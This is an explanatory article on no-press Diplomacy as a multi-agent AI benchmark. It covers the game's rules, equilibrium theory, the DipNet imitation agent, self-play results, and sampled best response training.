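# No-press Diplomacy as a test of multi-agent play, and the double-oracle self-play method behind DORA

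## The rules of Diplomacy and the game theory it calls for

Diplomacy is a board game for seven players, each controlling one of the great powers of Europe in the years before the First World War. Allan B. Calhamer devised it in 1954 and published it in 1959. In the ordinary game, or full-press Diplomacy, players negotiate before every turn, but their promises don't bind them. No-press Diplomacy, or gunboat, is the same game without negotiation, so players can propose alliances only by moving units on the map.

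Artificial intelligence researchers use no-press Diplomacy as a test because a player often has more than 10²⁰ possible moves in a single turn, and the player's six opponents are also the only possible allies. Agents for the game range from DipNet, which learned in 2019 by copying human games, to the language models of 2025 and 2026. One of them, DORA, learned without any human games. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) found in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* that DORA beat top human players in a two-player version of the game, France against Austria. In the full seven-player game, against six copies of a strong agent that had learned from people, it scored somewhat less than an equal share. Under the game's rules, the number of players has a lot to do with this difference.

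### The board and the turn

The map has 75 locations, 56 on land and 19 at sea. Of the land locations, 34 are supply centers, and a player may keep one unit on the board for each center they control. A player who controls 18 centers, a bare majority, wins. Russia begins with four centers and four units, and the other six powers begin with three of each. The remaining twelve centers start without an owner, and players usually capture them in the first few moves. After that, a player can gain a center only by taking it from another player.

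Units are either armies, which move on land, or fleets, which move at sea and along coasts. No location can hold more than one unit. Each game year has a Spring turn and a Fall turn, and in each turn every player secretly writes one order for each unit:

- **Hold:** the unit stays where it is.
- **Move:** the unit goes to an adjacent location. If another unit is there, this is an attack.
- **Support:** the unit stays put and lends its strength to another unit, which may belong to another player.
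- **Convoy:** a fleet at sea carries an army from one coast to another.

Everyone then reveals their orders at once, and the orders take effect together. A unit that is forced out of its location retreats to a free adjacent one or leaves the board. Centers change hands only after the Fall turn, so an army that enters a center in Spring and leaves in Fall does not capture it. Players with more centers than units may then build new units in their home centers, and players with fewer centers than units must remove the extra units.

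Diplomacy has no dice or cards. According to Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023), the only element of chance is the draw at the start that decides who plays which country.

An *order* goes to one unit, and an *action* is the full set of orders that a player submits in a turn. A unit has 26 legal orders on average, so a player with 15 units has roughly 26¹⁵ possible actions, or about 1.7 × 10²¹.

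### How support decides a battle

All units are equally strong, so one unit alone cannot dislodge another. Each valid support adds one to the strength of the unit it helps, and an attack succeeds only if it is stronger than whatever opposes it.

Renegade Game Studios illustrates this with a fight over Burgundy, which a German army holds. A French army in Marseilles attacks the province, and a French army in Gascony supports the attack. The attack has strength 2 and the defence has strength 1, so the French army from Marseilles enters Burgundy and the German army has to retreat. If the army in Marseilles had attacked without support, the strengths would have been 1 against 1 and neither army would have moved.

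Germany's allies can stop the attack by cutting the support. If a hostile army in Spain moves against Gascony, the French army there can no longer give support, even if the move from Spain fails. An attack from the province under assault cuts support only if it dislodges the supporting unit, so the German army in Burgundy cannot cut the support merely by attacking Gascony.

A support can also fail with no enemy involved. A support order names the unit it supports, where that unit starts and where it is going, and all of this must match the order that unit receives. Suppose the help for France comes from an English army in Picardy, which also borders Burgundy. England wants Germany to lose the province, expects the French to attack from Paris, and orders Picardy to support a move from Paris to Burgundy. France instead attacks from Marseilles, with no other support. The English support fails,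 so the fight is 1 against 1 and the German army stays where it is. In the full-press game, France could have prevented this by telling England beforehand where it would attack from, but in the no-press game England has to guess.

### Scoring a draw

Many games end without a winner. Experienced players tend to combine against anyone who gets close to 18 centers, and the survivors then agree to a draw. Some hosts split the point equally among the survivors. Most of the research uses the sum-of-squares score instead, in which player *i*, with *C*ᵢ centers, receives

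*C*ᵢ² / (*C*₁² + *C*₂² + … + *C*₇²).

If three players survive with 16, 12 and 6 centers, the squares are 256, 144 and 36, which add up to 436. The leader scores 256/436, or 58.7%, the second player 33.0% and the third 8.3%. An equal split would have given each a third. Squaring favors the leader, who holds only 47% of the centers on the board.

The seven players' scores always add up to 1, so a player can gain only what others lose. No-press Diplomacy is strategically equivalent to a zero-sum game, because subtracting 1/7 from every score would make the total zero without changing which moves players prefer. Seven equally strong players would average 1/7 each, about 14.3%.

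### Terms for agents and their strategies

A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions that gives each action a probability in every position. In the agents discussed here, a neural network called the *policy network* computes these probabilities. A neural network is a large mathematical function whose settings are adjusted step by step during training. The *value network* estimates every player's final score from a position, so in Diplomacy it produces seven numbers that add up to 1. When an agent looks ahead, the policy network narrows an enormous number of actions to a few worth considering, and the value network estimates how good the resulting positions are, so the agent doesn't have to play the game out to its end.

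*Imitation learning* trains a network to predict the moves that humans made in recorded games. *Securing Equal Share* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reduces *self-play* to a short loop. The learner assumes that every opponent uses the learner's own current strategy, samples an action for each player from that strategy, works out which of its own actions would have earned a higher payoff, and shifts its strategy towards them. It then repeats these steps with the new strategy. The loop uses no information about how other people play.

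Three more terms come from game theory. A *best response* is the strategy that scores highest against given strategies of the other players. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the rest. Write π for the whole set of strategies, π₋ᵢ for those of everyone except player *i*, and *V*ᵢ for player *i*'s expected score. Then π is a Nash equilibrium if

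*V*ᵢ(π) ≥ *V*ᵢ(π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ) for every player *i* and every alternative strategy π′ᵢ.

*Exploitability* measures how far a set of strategies falls short of this. One holds everybody else's strategy fixed, lets a single player switch to a best response, and measures that player's gain. Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, average this gain over the players. Nobody can compute an exact best response in a game as large as Diplomacy, so researchers train a second agent to beat the first. Its winnings set a lower limit on exploitability, since a better-trained agent might win more.

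### Why players must randomise

A chess player sees the opponent's last move before replying, but in Diplomacy all orders take effect at the same time. If opponents can predict a player's orders, they gain the same advantage as if they had read them in advance.

A small game shows what follows from this. An attacker can strike a western or an eastern center, and the defender's only unit can cover just one of them. The numbers, invented for this example, are the attacker's payoffs. The defender's are the same with the sign reversed.

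| | Defender covers west | Defender covers east |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacker strikes west** | −1 | 2 |
| **Attacker strikes east** | 1 | −3 |

If the attacker always strikes west, a defender who has noticed will always cover west, and the attacker loses 1 every time. Always striking east is worse, at a loss of 3. The way out is to mix. Let the attacker strike west with probability *p*. Against a defender who covers west, the attacker then expects

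−1·*p* + 1·(1 − *p*) = 1 − 2*p*,

and against a defender who covers east,

2·*p* − 3·(1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 3.

The first amount falls as *p* rises and the second grows, so the worse of the two is highest where they are equal. They are equal when 7*p* = 4, or *p* = 4/7, and both are then −1/7. An attacker who strikes west with probability 4/7 each turn therefore loses an average of 1/7 of a point per turn, whatever the defender does.

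The same method gives the defender's mixture. If the defender covers west with probability *q*, striking west earns the attacker 2 − 3*q* and striking east earns 4*q* − 3. These are equal at *q* = 5/7, where both are again −1/7. The two mixtures together form the Nash equilibrium, and −1/7 is the *value* of the game.

A defender can exploit an attacker who mixes moves in the wrong proportions. An attacker who tosses a fair coin expects 0 against a defender who covers west but −1/2 against one who covers east. A defender who has worked this out will always cover east and gain half a point per turn instead of a seventh, an improvement of 5/14 of a point.

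A real turn of Diplomacy is a guessing game of this kind, but each player has far more options. Several agents use a procedure called regret matching to approximate the right mixture of those options.

### What an equilibrium guarantees to two players

The attacker's mixture of 4/7 and 3/7 is safe because it yields −1/7 however well or badly the opponent plays, so the attacker doesn't need to know anything about the opponent. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite two-player zero-sum game has safe strategies like this one. As lecture notes from the University of Notre Dame state the theorem, one player has a mixed strategy that secures at least the value of the game whatever the opponent does, and the opponent has one that holds the first player to at most that value.

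At an equilibrium, by definition, the opponent cannot gain by switching to another strategy. When there are only two players and the total payoff is fixed, the first player can lose only what the opponent gains. So if the opponent leaves the equilibrium, the first player does at least as well as before.

In a balanced game, where the value is zero, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy therefore does not lose on average to any opponent. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) attributes the success of self-play in chess, Go and two-player poker to this fact. Sound self-play methods converge to such an equilibrium, and an agent that has reached one does not need to know how people play. It also does not matter which equilibrium the agent finds, because all equilibria in these games have the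 same value.

### Why the guarantee fails with three or more

The short argument fails when there are three players. Nobody gains by switching strategies alone, as before. But an opponent who switches and gains nothing may still make the first player lose, with the third player gaining the difference. The definition of equilibrium also does not cover two opponents switching together.

Ge and colleagues show the failure with a majority-voting game. Each of three players picks 0 or 1. If all three agree, everyone gets 0. Otherwise the two in the majority get 1/2 each and the odd one out gets −1, so the payoffs always sum to zero. "Everyone picks 0" is a Nash equilibrium, since anyone who switched alone would lose a point, and "everyone picks 1" is another for the same reason. If one player has learned the first equilibrium and the other two have learned the second, the player who picks 0 loses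 a point every round, even though all three are following exact equilibrium strategies.

Randomising does not help much here. A player who picks 0 with probability *p* has an expected payoff of −*p* against two opponents who always pick 1, and −(1 − *p*) against two who always pick 0. The most the player can guarantee is −1/2, by flipping a fair coin, although by symmetry an equal share of the game would be 0. Self-play does not help either, because a learner that practises only against itself may settle on 0 or on 1 without learning which one its future opponents will use.

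Knowledge of the opponents would help. In the same paper, Ge and colleagues prove that two conditions matter for securing an equal share in symmetric games like this one. All the opponents must use the same strategy, and they must change it slowly enough for a learner to model them. If either condition fails, there are games in which no learner can be sure of an equal share. Ge and colleagues argue that a large gaming site comes close to meeting both conditions, because opponents there come from one big pool of players whose habits change slowly.

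Cooperation can help players even in a zero-sum game, because only the total over all the players is fixed, and any smaller group can still do better together at the expense of the rest. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, studied the majority game on a different scale: 1/3 each if all agree, otherwise 1/2 for each player in the majority and nothing for the odd one out. They fixed one player to a single action and let the other two learn. The two learners could have allied on the opposite action and taken 1/2 each. From almost every starting point, they instead learned to copy the fixed player, for 1/3 each, because the alliance requires trust. An ally who breaks it is still in the majority and still gets 1/2, while the ally who keeps it gets nothing. Hughes and colleagues also generated 1,000 three-player games at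 random and found a dilemma of this sort in 54% of them.

Larger games may have infinitely many equilibria. Facebook AI illustrated this with the Lemonade Stand game when it presented Pluribus, its six-player poker agent. Each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others, so any even spacing is an equilibrium. If three players choose points on a clock face, two might aim for the equilibrium at 12, 4 and 8 o'clock and take 12 and 8, while the third aims for the one at 2, 6 and 10 and takes 6. The players at 6 and 8 are then two hours apart instead of four, though all three calculated an equilibrium correctly.

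The missing guarantee matters more in some games than in others. Pluribus learned six-player poker by self-play and still beat professionals, but poker players have little to gain from coordinating. Coordination matters more in Diplomacy, because a support has to match a move exactly. In the fight over Burgundy, France may attack from Paris or from Marseilles, and England may support either attack. If both expect Paris, neither gains by switching alone, and the same is true if both expect Marseilles. Each is a *convention*, a way to coordinate that works only as long as the others follow it too. If an agent has taught itself the Marseilles convention and then plays with people who have always used Paris, it will attack without support and fail to take Burgundy.

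## What the game without talk tests, and DipNet, the agent that set the benchmark

No-press Diplomacy attracts researchers because it combines the problem of conventions, which they could study in much smaller games, with an enormous choice of moves and simultaneous play, while leaving out language. *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) presented DipNet, the first strong agent to learn the game from records of human play. Most later agents reuse DipNet's data, network design or testing method.

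### The number of possible moves

Since 18 centers win the game, nobody ever gives orders to more than 17 units, which allow about 26¹⁷ actions, or roughly 10²⁴.

That is one player's choice. Anthony, Eccles and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration*, estimated the number of combined choices for all seven players by counting the legal orders in 21,831 human games. On the opening turn, 22 units have about ten legal orders each, giving about 10²² combinations. The median movement turn had about 10⁴⁶ combinations, and the largest had about 10⁶⁴. They estimate that a whole game can unfold in about 10⁹⁰⁰ ways, compared with 10¹²³ for chess.

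These figures somewhat overstate the difficulty, because many combinations of orders lead to the same position. A support order changes nothing if the supported unit does something else or meets no opposition. But this also makes the game harder to learn by trial and error. As Bakhtin and colleagues note in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, a crucial support often has the same effect as doing nothing unless other orders match it exactly. An agent can therefore try the right order many times without seeing any benefit.

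### Go, poker, Hanabi and the game with talk

Other games that researchers have used as tests share some of these features, but not all of them.

| Game | Players | Payoffs | Options per turn | Order of play | Communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 2 | One player's gain is the other's loss | Hundreds | In turn | None |
| Six-player poker | 6 | Fixed total | At most thousands | In turn, with hidden cards | None, and the rules forbid collusion |
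| Hanabi | 2 to 5 | One score for the whole team | Under 50 | In turn, with hidden cards | A limited number of hints |
| No-press Diplomacy | 7 | Fixed total, but allies can gain together | Often over 10²⁰ | All at once | Only through orders |
| Full-press Diplomacy | 7 | Fixed total, but allies can gain together | Often over 10²⁰, plus messages | All at once, after talks | Private negotiation |

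Six-player poker seems to be the game most like Diplomacy, with many players and a fixed total, but most poker players fold early in a hand and leave two to compete. Anthony and colleagues cite this and the ban on collusion as reasons why the number of players matters less in poker than it seems to. In Diplomacy, two-player situations are rare and a player without allies seldom does well.

The cooperative card game Hanabi tests conventions more purely. Players see everyone's cards except their own and must together play cards of each color in order, from 1 to 5. Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *The Hanabi Challenge*, calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to describe every card it needs to play. So players read more into a hint than its literal content. If someone points out a player's only red card, that player may conclude it is ready to be played, because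 there would otherwise be little reason to mention it. The inference works only if both players reason the same way. Bard and colleagues found that agents trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts an agent's behavior according to the rewards it earns, could play reasonably well with their training partners but were unreliable with others.

The same difficulty arises in no-press Diplomacy, but there the partner is also a rival. A Hanabi player has no reason to mislead a teammate, whereas a Diplomacy player who supports a neighbor's attack may be offering an alliance or luring the neighbor's army away from a center it was guarding. Paquette and colleagues call this a *sequential social dilemma*, a situation in which people repeatedly face the same conflict between their own interest and the common one, and others remember what they did.

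Full-press Diplomacy also poses this dilemma, in a richer form, because players can make promises and break them. DeepMind (2022) used it to study agents that make agreements, and found that punishing those who broke an agreement removed most of what they gained by breaking it. But a full-press agent must also understand and produce messages, so if it plays badly, it is hard to tell whether its strategy or its language is at fault. The same agents can also compare differently in the two versions. In *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), OpenAI's language model o3 clearly outscored another model, Kimi-K2, without negotiation, but with negotiation the gap was small enough to be due to chance. Researchers still use the no-press game partly for this reason, and *DipLLM* (2025) trained a language model to play it.

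### Objections to the benchmark

One objection is that players can still communicate through their orders in the no-press game. According to Paquette and colleagues, players can, for example, propose an alliance by supporting another player's unit, declare war by moving units up to a border, and propose a draw by ordering a convoy to Switzerland, which no unit may enter. Some versions of the game reject impossible orders like this last one, while others accept them and publish them with the rest, so players can use them almost as a code.

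Players disagree about how much they can say this way. In a 2018 webDiplomacy forum discussion, *Is it still Diplomacy if there is no press?*, one player argued that support orders are enough to negotiate an alliance and influence others, and another flatly denied it.

Records of human games give a rough measure of how much coordination remains without talk. Paquette and colleagues counted how many support orders went to another player's unit, and how many of those were effective, meaning that the attack or defense would have failed without them. Support for other players made up almost the same share of support orders with and without talk, at 14.4% and 14.7%. But 23.6% of these supports were effective in games with private negotiation, and only 7.7% in games with none. So about one support order in 29 decisively helped another player when people could talk, and about one in 88 when they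 could not. The comparison probably makes no-press players look less cooperative than they are, since a support that isn't needed may be meant as a message. Even so, removing talk takes away much of the coordination but leaves some, so the no-press game can serve as a test of silent coordination.

Another objection is that most real situations lack Diplomacy's known rules and full information between turns. Anthony and colleagues acknowledge that their methods assume both. An agent can work out exactly where any combination of orders would lead, but nobody can do that for a business negotiation. However, the game isolates the problem of interest, because with no dice or hidden pieces, an agent is uncertain only about what the other players will do. Success in Diplomacy is therefore evidence that an agent can handle uncertainty about other players, but not uncertainty about how the world works.

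### Bots written by hand

Programmers have written Diplomacy bots since the 1980s. For most of that time they wrote the bots' rules for choosing moves by hand, and Anthony and colleagues describe the results as far weaker than human players. Jason van Hal, who wrote the best of these bots, considers the task much harder than programming a chess player because so many units move at once.

Many of the bots played on a common platform, the Diplomacy Artificial Intelligence Development Environment (DAIDE), which dates from 2002. Van Hal's page *DAIDE* describes it as the place where people can build bots and have them compete. DAIDE also defines 14 levels of a simple formal language for negotiation. A bot at level 0 plays without press, and one at level 20 can propose peace, alliances and particular orders.

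Two of the DAIDE bots became the standard opponents for later work. David Norman wrote DumbBot in two days, according to *David's Diplomacy AI Page*. DumbBot gives each province a value, ranks possible orders by those values, and applies a few rules to keep its units from getting in each other's way. Van Hal's bot, Albert, also tries to predict its opponents' moves. As van Hal explains in *About the AI*, it considers the best moves for every power, gives each set of orders a probability, and then repeatedly adjusts each probability based on the others. This usually takes 5 to 10 seconds a turn. Van Hal reports that Albert often predicted its author's moves, even those meant to be tricky.

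Like the equilibrium searches of later agents, Albert's procedure adjusts each player's probabilities in response to everyone else's. Albert's moves and their values come from its author's judgment about what makes a position good, whereas later agents learn this from data. An early attempt to learn the game through self-play, using patterns on the board, did not produce a strong player.

### The data and the game engine

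DipNet replaced the hand-written rules with imitation learning, which requires many examples. Its dataset, collected with the help of the team behind webDiplomacy, contained 156,468 anonymized human games. Only 33,279 of them were no-press games on the standard map. The rest were 105,266 games with private messages (the dataset didn't include the messages), 1,290 with public messages only, and 16,633 on other maps.

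The collection includes human play that a good player should not copy. Anthony and colleagues trained their own imitator on the same data and noticed that it sometimes failed to beat an opponent that moved at random. In those games it ordered all its units to hold, turn after turn. People who abandon an online game are recorded as giving the same orders, and the network had learned to copy them.

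Paquette and colleagues also wrote an open-source game engine, a program that applies the rules and rejects invalid orders. They made it compatible with DAIDE, so a neural network could play against Albert and DumbBot for the first time.

### How DipNet chooses its orders

DipNet's network has two parts. An *encoder* turns the position into numbers, and a *decoder* turns those numbers into orders.

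The encoder starts with a list of features for each of 81 places on the map (75 locations and six separate coasts). The features include the kind of province, any unit there and its owner, and who owns the supply center. A second set of features describes the orders from the previous movement turn, including which power supported which and against whom. In a game without messages, these orders are the best available evidence of who is allied with whom.

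The encoder then passes the features through 16 layers that share information between neighboring places. If *X* is a table with one row of numbers per place, each layer computes in essence

*X*′ = ReLU(γ ⊙ BatchNorm(*AXW* + *b*) + β) + *X*.

The matrix *A* records which places are adjacent, so multiplying by it mixes each place's row with those of its neighbors. The network learns the values of *W* and *b*. BatchNorm rescales the result, and γ and β adjust it according to the season and the power whose orders the network is predicting (⊙ multiplies the numbers one by one). ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the final "+ *X*" keeps the old information alongside the new. After one layer, the row for Paris contains information about Burgundy, and after two, it also contains information about Munich, which borders Burgundy but not Paris. The two most distant places on the map are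 eight steps apart, and a version with only eight layers predicted human orders almost as well as the full network.

The decoder has to choose among up to 10²⁴ actions, far too many to list. It avoids the problem by choosing one order at a time, working across the map roughly from top left to bottom right. For a player with *k* units, the probability of a whole action is

P(*o*₁, …, *o*ₖ) = P(*o*₁) · P(*o*₂ | *o*₁) · … · P(*o*ₖ | *o*₁, …, *o*ₖ₋₁),

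where each factor also depends on the position. At each step the decoder rules out illegal orders and divides the probability among the rest. For 17 units it makes 17 choices from about 26 orders each, so it computes some 442 probabilities.

Feeding the earlier orders into the later choices lets a player's own units work together. Suppose the French army in Paris moves to Burgundy half the time, and Marseilles supports this move half the time. If the network chose the two orders independently, Marseilles would support a move that Paris was making in only a quarter of all turns, and in another quarter it would support a move that Paris was not making. DipNet chooses the order for Paris first, so it can make the support likely only when Paris is moving to Burgundy. It cannot do the same for an ally's units, because the ally chooses at the same time. Cooperation between players has to come from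 habits the network learned from the data.

Paquette and colleagues tested DipNet's predictions on games kept out of its training. Given a person's real orders for the earlier units, it predicted the next unit's order correctly 61.3% of the time, compared with 47.5% when it had to rely on its own earlier choices. It predicted a player's full set of orders correctly 23.5% of the time. The record of the previous turn mattered most for coordination late in the sequence. For the sixteenth unit, DipNet predicted 32.2% of support orders correctly, compared with 25.9% for a version that saw only the current board.

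### One against six and six against one

An agent can predict human moves well and still play badly, so Paquette and colleagues also needed to test agents in matches. In a *one-against-six test*, one copy of agent A plays one power and six copies of agent B play the others. If A and B are equally strong, A should average 1/7 of the points, or 14.3%. The *six-against-one test* swaps the roles, with six copies of A and one of B. Testers have to vary which power the lone agent plays, because some powers are stronger than others. In the human games, Turkey won 7.2% of the time and Italy 3.6%.

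The one-against-six test resembles a person's position when joining a game, since each player controls one power and wants to do well among whoever else is there. In game theory terms, if one A scores more than 1/7 against six Bs, B's strategy is not an equilibrium when everyone uses it, and the excess is a lower limit on B's exploitability. Gray and colleagues invited two of the world's leading players to play alone against six copies of DipNet, and the players averaged 39.1% over 35 games. DipNet's exploitability is therefore at least about 25 percentage points, a sign of serious weaknesses that a good player can find.

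However, A may score highly because it is well adapted to B, not because it is the better player in general. It could do badly against six copies of a third agent, or lose its advantage once the other players adjusted to its play.

The six-against-one test shows whether a group of A's can withstand an outsider, which doesn't necessarily take skill. Anthony and colleagues describe a group of agents that all play moves fixed in advance and unite against anyone who deviates. Such a group would defeat nearly any lone newcomer without being good at Diplomacy. The group's own scores also change little, because six players share whatever the outsider loses. Even if the outsider gets nothing, each of the six averages only 16.7%.

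The two tests are more informative together. If A does better than 1/7 among B's and B does worse than 1/7 among A's, players who copy whatever succeeds would tend to switch from B to A. But neither test covers a table with several kinds of player, which is normal online, so Paquette and colleagues also ran 1,378 games with randomly mixed agents. They rated the agents with TrueSkill, which estimates skill from the order in which players finish. The most direct test is to seat an agent anonymously among six people, as Bakhtin and colleagues did in a 200-game tournament for their 2022 paper.

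### DipNet against the older bots

DipNet beat the hand-written bots by a wide margin. The table gives the results of the matches in both directions.

| Lone player | Six opponents | Lone player won | Lone player was eliminated | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DipNet | DumbBot | 74.8% | 0.6% | 950 |
| DumbBot | DipNet | 0.0% | 95.0% | 950 |
| DipNet | Albert | 28.9% | 23.1% | 208 |
| Albert | DipNet | 5.8% | 81.3% | 278 |

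If all seven players were equally strong, each would win at most 14.3% of games, and fewer if some games were drawn. One DipNet won twice that share against six Alberts, while one Albert won less than half of it against six DipNets. In games with a mix of players, DipNet had a TrueSkill rating of 28.1 and Albert 24.5. DipNet did better in all three setups, so its advantage is hard to attribute to a lucky match of styles.

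People could soon play against versions of DipNet on webDiplomacy. In a 2020 forum thread there, *AI bots on webDiplomacy*, one player complained that the bots supported each other and almost never supported the human, and suspected unfair collaboration. Another user, who knew how the bots worked, answered that they could not communicate and had no information about which player was human, but had all trained on the same data. If people playing France had often made a certain move with English support, the French bot was likely to make that move and the English bot to support it.

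This is a convention like the one in the Burgundy example, and the bots had acquired it without any agreement. The same user said the bots became erratic late in the game. Openings resemble each other, so the training data contained thousands of examples, but a particular endgame might have occurred once or never.

### Self-play after imitation

An imitator has no reason to play better than the people it copies. Paquette and colleagues tried to improve DipNet by continuing its training with self-play, using an *actor-critic* method called A2C. The *actor* is the policy network, and the *critic* is a value network that predicts the reward still to come. Training compares what happened with what the critic expected. Leaving out the discount on later rewards, the difference is

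*r*ₜ + *r*ₜ₊₁ + … + *r*ₜ₊₁₄ + *V*(*s*ₜ₊₁₅) − *V*(*s*ₜ).

This adds the rewards of the next 15 steps to the critic's estimate for the position reached, then subtracts its estimate for the position before those steps. Training makes the chosen orders more likely if the result is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Half of the reward came from supply centers, at +1 for each one gained and −1 for each one lost. The other half came at the end of the game, when the winner received 34 points or, in a draw, the players split them in proportion to their centers. One network played all seven powers and learned from all of them for about a million steps.

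The self-play version's overall TrueSkill rating was 27.4 and the imitator's was 28.1, a difference that Paquette and colleagues do not consider significant. The one-against-six tests were more informative, and two other teams repeated them.

| Lone agent | Six opponents | Paquette and colleagues | Anthony and colleagues | Gray and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play DipNet | Imitation DipNet | 17.5% | 15.1% | 18.9% |
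| Imitation DipNet | Self-play DipNet | 6.5% | 8.3% | 6.7% |
| Self-play DipNet | The testers' own imitator | – | 15.3% | 10.5% |
| Imitation DipNet | The testers' own imitator | – | 16.3% | 11.6% |

The three columns use different measures. The first column gives the share of games in which the lone agent won or finished with the most centers. Anthony and colleagues gave one point for a win and split the point equally among the survivors of an unfinished game, while Gray and colleagues used the sum-of-squares score. An equal share is about 14.3% on each measure.

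All three teams found that copies of the self-play version played well against a lone imitator, which got about half an equal share. There is less evidence for the claim, in Bakhtin and colleagues' 2022 paper, that self-play made DipNet weaker among imitators of humans. Against six copies of the original imitator, the self-play version scored at least an equal share in every test. It did worse than the imitator only among the imitators built by the other two teams, and only by about one percentage point. In Gray and colleagues' test, a gap that small could be chance.

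How self-play works explains most of this pattern. At the start of training, the self-play agent's opponents were copies of the imitator, so it first learned what beats the imitator. All six opponents changed as the network changed, and training then rewarded whatever worked against the new versions. Nothing in the reward kept the agent close to human habits. Anthony and colleagues saw both stages when they trained their own A2C agent. Its score against six imitators rose for about 3 million steps and then gradually fell. DipNet's self-play may have ended before the fall began, although the two papers may not count steps in the same way.

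The self-play agents also supported other powers' units more often than the imitators did (9.1% of support orders, against 7.4%), but a smaller share of those supports were effective (5.3%, against 10.2%). The reward helps explain this. If an English army helps France take Munich from Germany, France gains a point, Germany loses one and England gets nothing at the time. England benefits only if the favor pays off later, and the agents have to learn that connection by playing against others that rarely return favors. Paquette and colleagues note that simple methods of this type also fail to learn cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which both do well if they cooperate but each is tempted to cheat.

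One user in the webDiplomacy thread viewed the change more favorably, arguing that the bot's purpose is to win, not to support others, and that supporting others may not be worth much without talk. The matches among DipNet imitators are consistent with this, since the self-play version did well in them despite cooperating less effectively.

But the loss of cooperation does not appear in every measure. Anthony and colleagues counted a support as successful if the other player gave the matching order, whether or not it decided the battle. By that standard, an A2C agent offered support less often than an imitator, but its support succeeded more often. They also found that powers within reach of each other were less often at peace in A2C games, and that peace on one turn was less predictive of peace on the next. An imitator that has learned from people to expect peace to last would be badly prepared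 for six A2C opponents.

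## Two agents of 2020 that improved on human imitation: best response policy iteration and SearchBot

Self-play did not make DipNet clearly stronger. Two teams did better in 2020 by having an agent try several actions for the current turn and compare the resulting positions. Anthony and colleagues at DeepMind used this lookahead in training. They taught a network to copy the actions the lookahead selected, and the trained network then played without it. Gray and colleagues at Facebook AI Research used lookahead during play, in an agent called SearchBot. Both teams started with a network that, like DipNet, imitated human games, and used it to suggest which actions to try.

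### Sampled best response

An exact best response in Diplomacy is out of reach, because it would mean comparing all of a player's actions against every combination of opposing actions and following each result to the end of the game. Anthony and colleagues approximate it with a procedure called *sampled best response*. For player *i* in position *s*, it has four steps:

1. Sample *n* combinations of actions for the other six players from a policy network. Call them *b*₁, …, *b*ₙ.
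2. Sample a number of candidate actions for player *i*, from the same policy network or a different one.
3. Work out the position that each candidate would lead to against each combination, and use the value network to estimate player *i*'s final score from there.
4. Average each candidate's estimates, and choose the candidate with the highest average.

In symbols, the estimate for a candidate *c* is

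*Q*(*c*) = [*V*ᵢ(*T*(*s*, *c*, *b*₁)) + … + *V*ᵢ(*T*(*s*, *c*, *b*ₙ))] / *n*,

where *T* gives the next position under the rules and *V*ᵢ is the value network's estimate for player *i*.

In training, Anthony and colleagues used 16 candidates and only two combinations of opposing actions, which made 32 positions to evaluate per player. Every candidate faced the same two combinations. Otherwise, a weak candidate might score higher than a stronger one only because its sampled opponents played badly.

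Estimates from two samples are rough, but the roughness helps in a game where players have to randomise. In the small game from the first section, an attacker strikes west or east and the defender can cover only one of them. If the defender tosses a fair coin, striking west earns the attacker half a point on average and striking east loses one, so an exact best response always strikes west. A defender who noticed this would always cover west and win a point every turn. Sampled best response with two samples strikes east only when both samples show the defender covering west, which happens a quarter of the time. Against this attacker, a defender who always covers west wins only half a point per turn on average.

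### Training against past opponents

Sampled best response improves the choice on a single turn. Anthony and colleagues build a stronger agent from it through *best response policy iteration*. The agent plays all seven powers in a series of games, using sampled best response to choose every action. A new policy network then learns to predict those actions, and a new value network learns to predict how the games ended. The next round of games uses both networks.

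DipNet's self-play gave points for capturing centers, but here the reward depends only on the game's outcome. A winner gets one point. After the first two years, each game has a 5% chance per year of ending in a draw, in which case the players share the point in proportion to their centers, so even a player with no hope of winning has a reason to keep its centers.

The designer still has to decide which policy to sample the opponents' actions from. The simplest choice is the latest policy network, which gives *iterated best response* (IBR), but the agent may then cycle through the same strategies. In the small game, if the attacker strikes west, the defender's best response is to cover west. The attacker then switches to striking east, the defender covers east, and the attacker goes back to striking west.

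*Fictitious play*, which George Brown proposed in 1951, avoids this by having each player respond to the opponents' average play over all past rounds. In the small game, the attacker strikes west if the defender has covered west in fewer than 5/7 of past rounds, and east otherwise. The defender covers west if the attacker has struck there in more than 4/7 of past rounds, and east otherwise. The players still switch between west and east, but the share of rounds in which they choose west approaches 4/7 for the attacker and 5/7 for the defender, which is the Nash equilibrium. Julia Robinson proved in the same year that the averages approach an equilibrium in every finite two-player zero-sum game.

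With more players, the guarantee is weaker. Anthony and colleagues prove that an idealized, continuous-time version of fictitious play leads to a *coarse correlated equilibrium* in games with any number of players. This is a probability distribution over everyone's combined actions in which no player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed action. The guarantee applies to players who have learned together, so it doesn't protect an agent that meets opponents with other conventions.

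Anthony and colleagues compared IBR with two approximations of fictitious play, which they call FPPI-1 and FPPI-2.

| Variant | Source of the opponents' sampled actions | What the new policy network learns |
|---|---|---|
| IBR | The latest network | The latest best response |
| FPPI-1 | The latest network, which stands for the average of past play | The average of all best responses so far |
| FPPI-2 | A past network, chosen at random | The latest best response |

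FPPI-1 learns an average by picking an earlier round at random before each game and recreating the best response from that round, so the network keeps copying old and possibly weak play. FPPI-2 avoids this by using past networks only as opponents and taking the values and half of the candidates from its newest networks. In all three variants, the other half comes from the original imitation network.

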